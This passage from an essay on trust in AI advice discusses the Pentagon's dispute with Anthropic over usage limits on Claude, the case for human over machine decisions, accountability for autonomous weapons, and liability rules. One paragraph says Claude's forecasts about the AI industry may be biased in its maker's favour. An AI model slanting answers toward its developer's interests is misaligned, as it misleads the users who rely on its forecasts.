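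The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a buyer can doubt a supplier without doubting its product. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the company's attempts to enforce limits on the use of Claude, and the Pentagon then authorised seven more suppliers. They disagreed about what the military could do with the model, not about its accuracy. American forces used Claude in the Iran campaign while the Pentagon was cutting ties with the company.

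A commander could think Claude's answers were the best available and still hesitate to depend on a supplier that might restrict their use during a war. Having eight suppliers reduces this risk but doesn't make any one answer more reliable. The distrust was mutual, since a company that enforces limits is unwilling to leave every use to the customer's judgment.

Doubts about the company that supplies a model are sometimes a good reason to doubt the model's answers. For example, someone thinking of investing in Anthropic has reason to be wary of Claude's forecasts for the AI industry, given the bias described earlier, though the same suspicion is a poor reason to reject Claude's arithmetic.

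### Bias or good reason?

Preferring a human decision can be reasonable even when the machine is more accurate. A patient who knows that the computer succeeds 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, and still chooses the doctor, may value a human decision enough to accept the extra risk. She is entitled to make that choice for herself, but it is harder to defend when a doctor, official or commander makes it for someone else, who then bears the risk.

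Other preferences depend on beliefs that may be false. For example, some people want a human to decide because they believe a human will make an exception, but humans may do this rarely, or only for some people. In Jauernig and colleagues' experiment, most of the humans who could change the rule did not change it.

Wanting someone to answer for mistakes is a legitimate reason to prefer a human decision, but only if humans do answer for them. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that gaps in accountability for autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those for human soldiers. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that the two are hard to compare because armies increasingly combine human decisions with AI advice. Heller's test is fair for choosing between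 a weapon and a soldier, but less useful for decision support, where the commander, the analyst and the software company can each blame the others.

Changing the rules can reduce this kind of distrust without changing the model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover full compensation from any company or user that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. They also note that the European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, so victims will not have to prove that the maker was negligent. In the radiology experiment, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong made them more lenient towards a doctor who had agreed with it. Senior officers also trusted military AI more when it was regulated, which suggests that such rules matter.

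Requiring a human to sign off on the machine's decision is a poor substitute for such rules. The signer takes the blame but lacks the time or authority to change the outcome, so the signature offers little to people who want a human to use discretion. In Jauernig and colleagues' experiment, two thirds of the workers did not prefer a human who could change the rule only by giving up their own pay.
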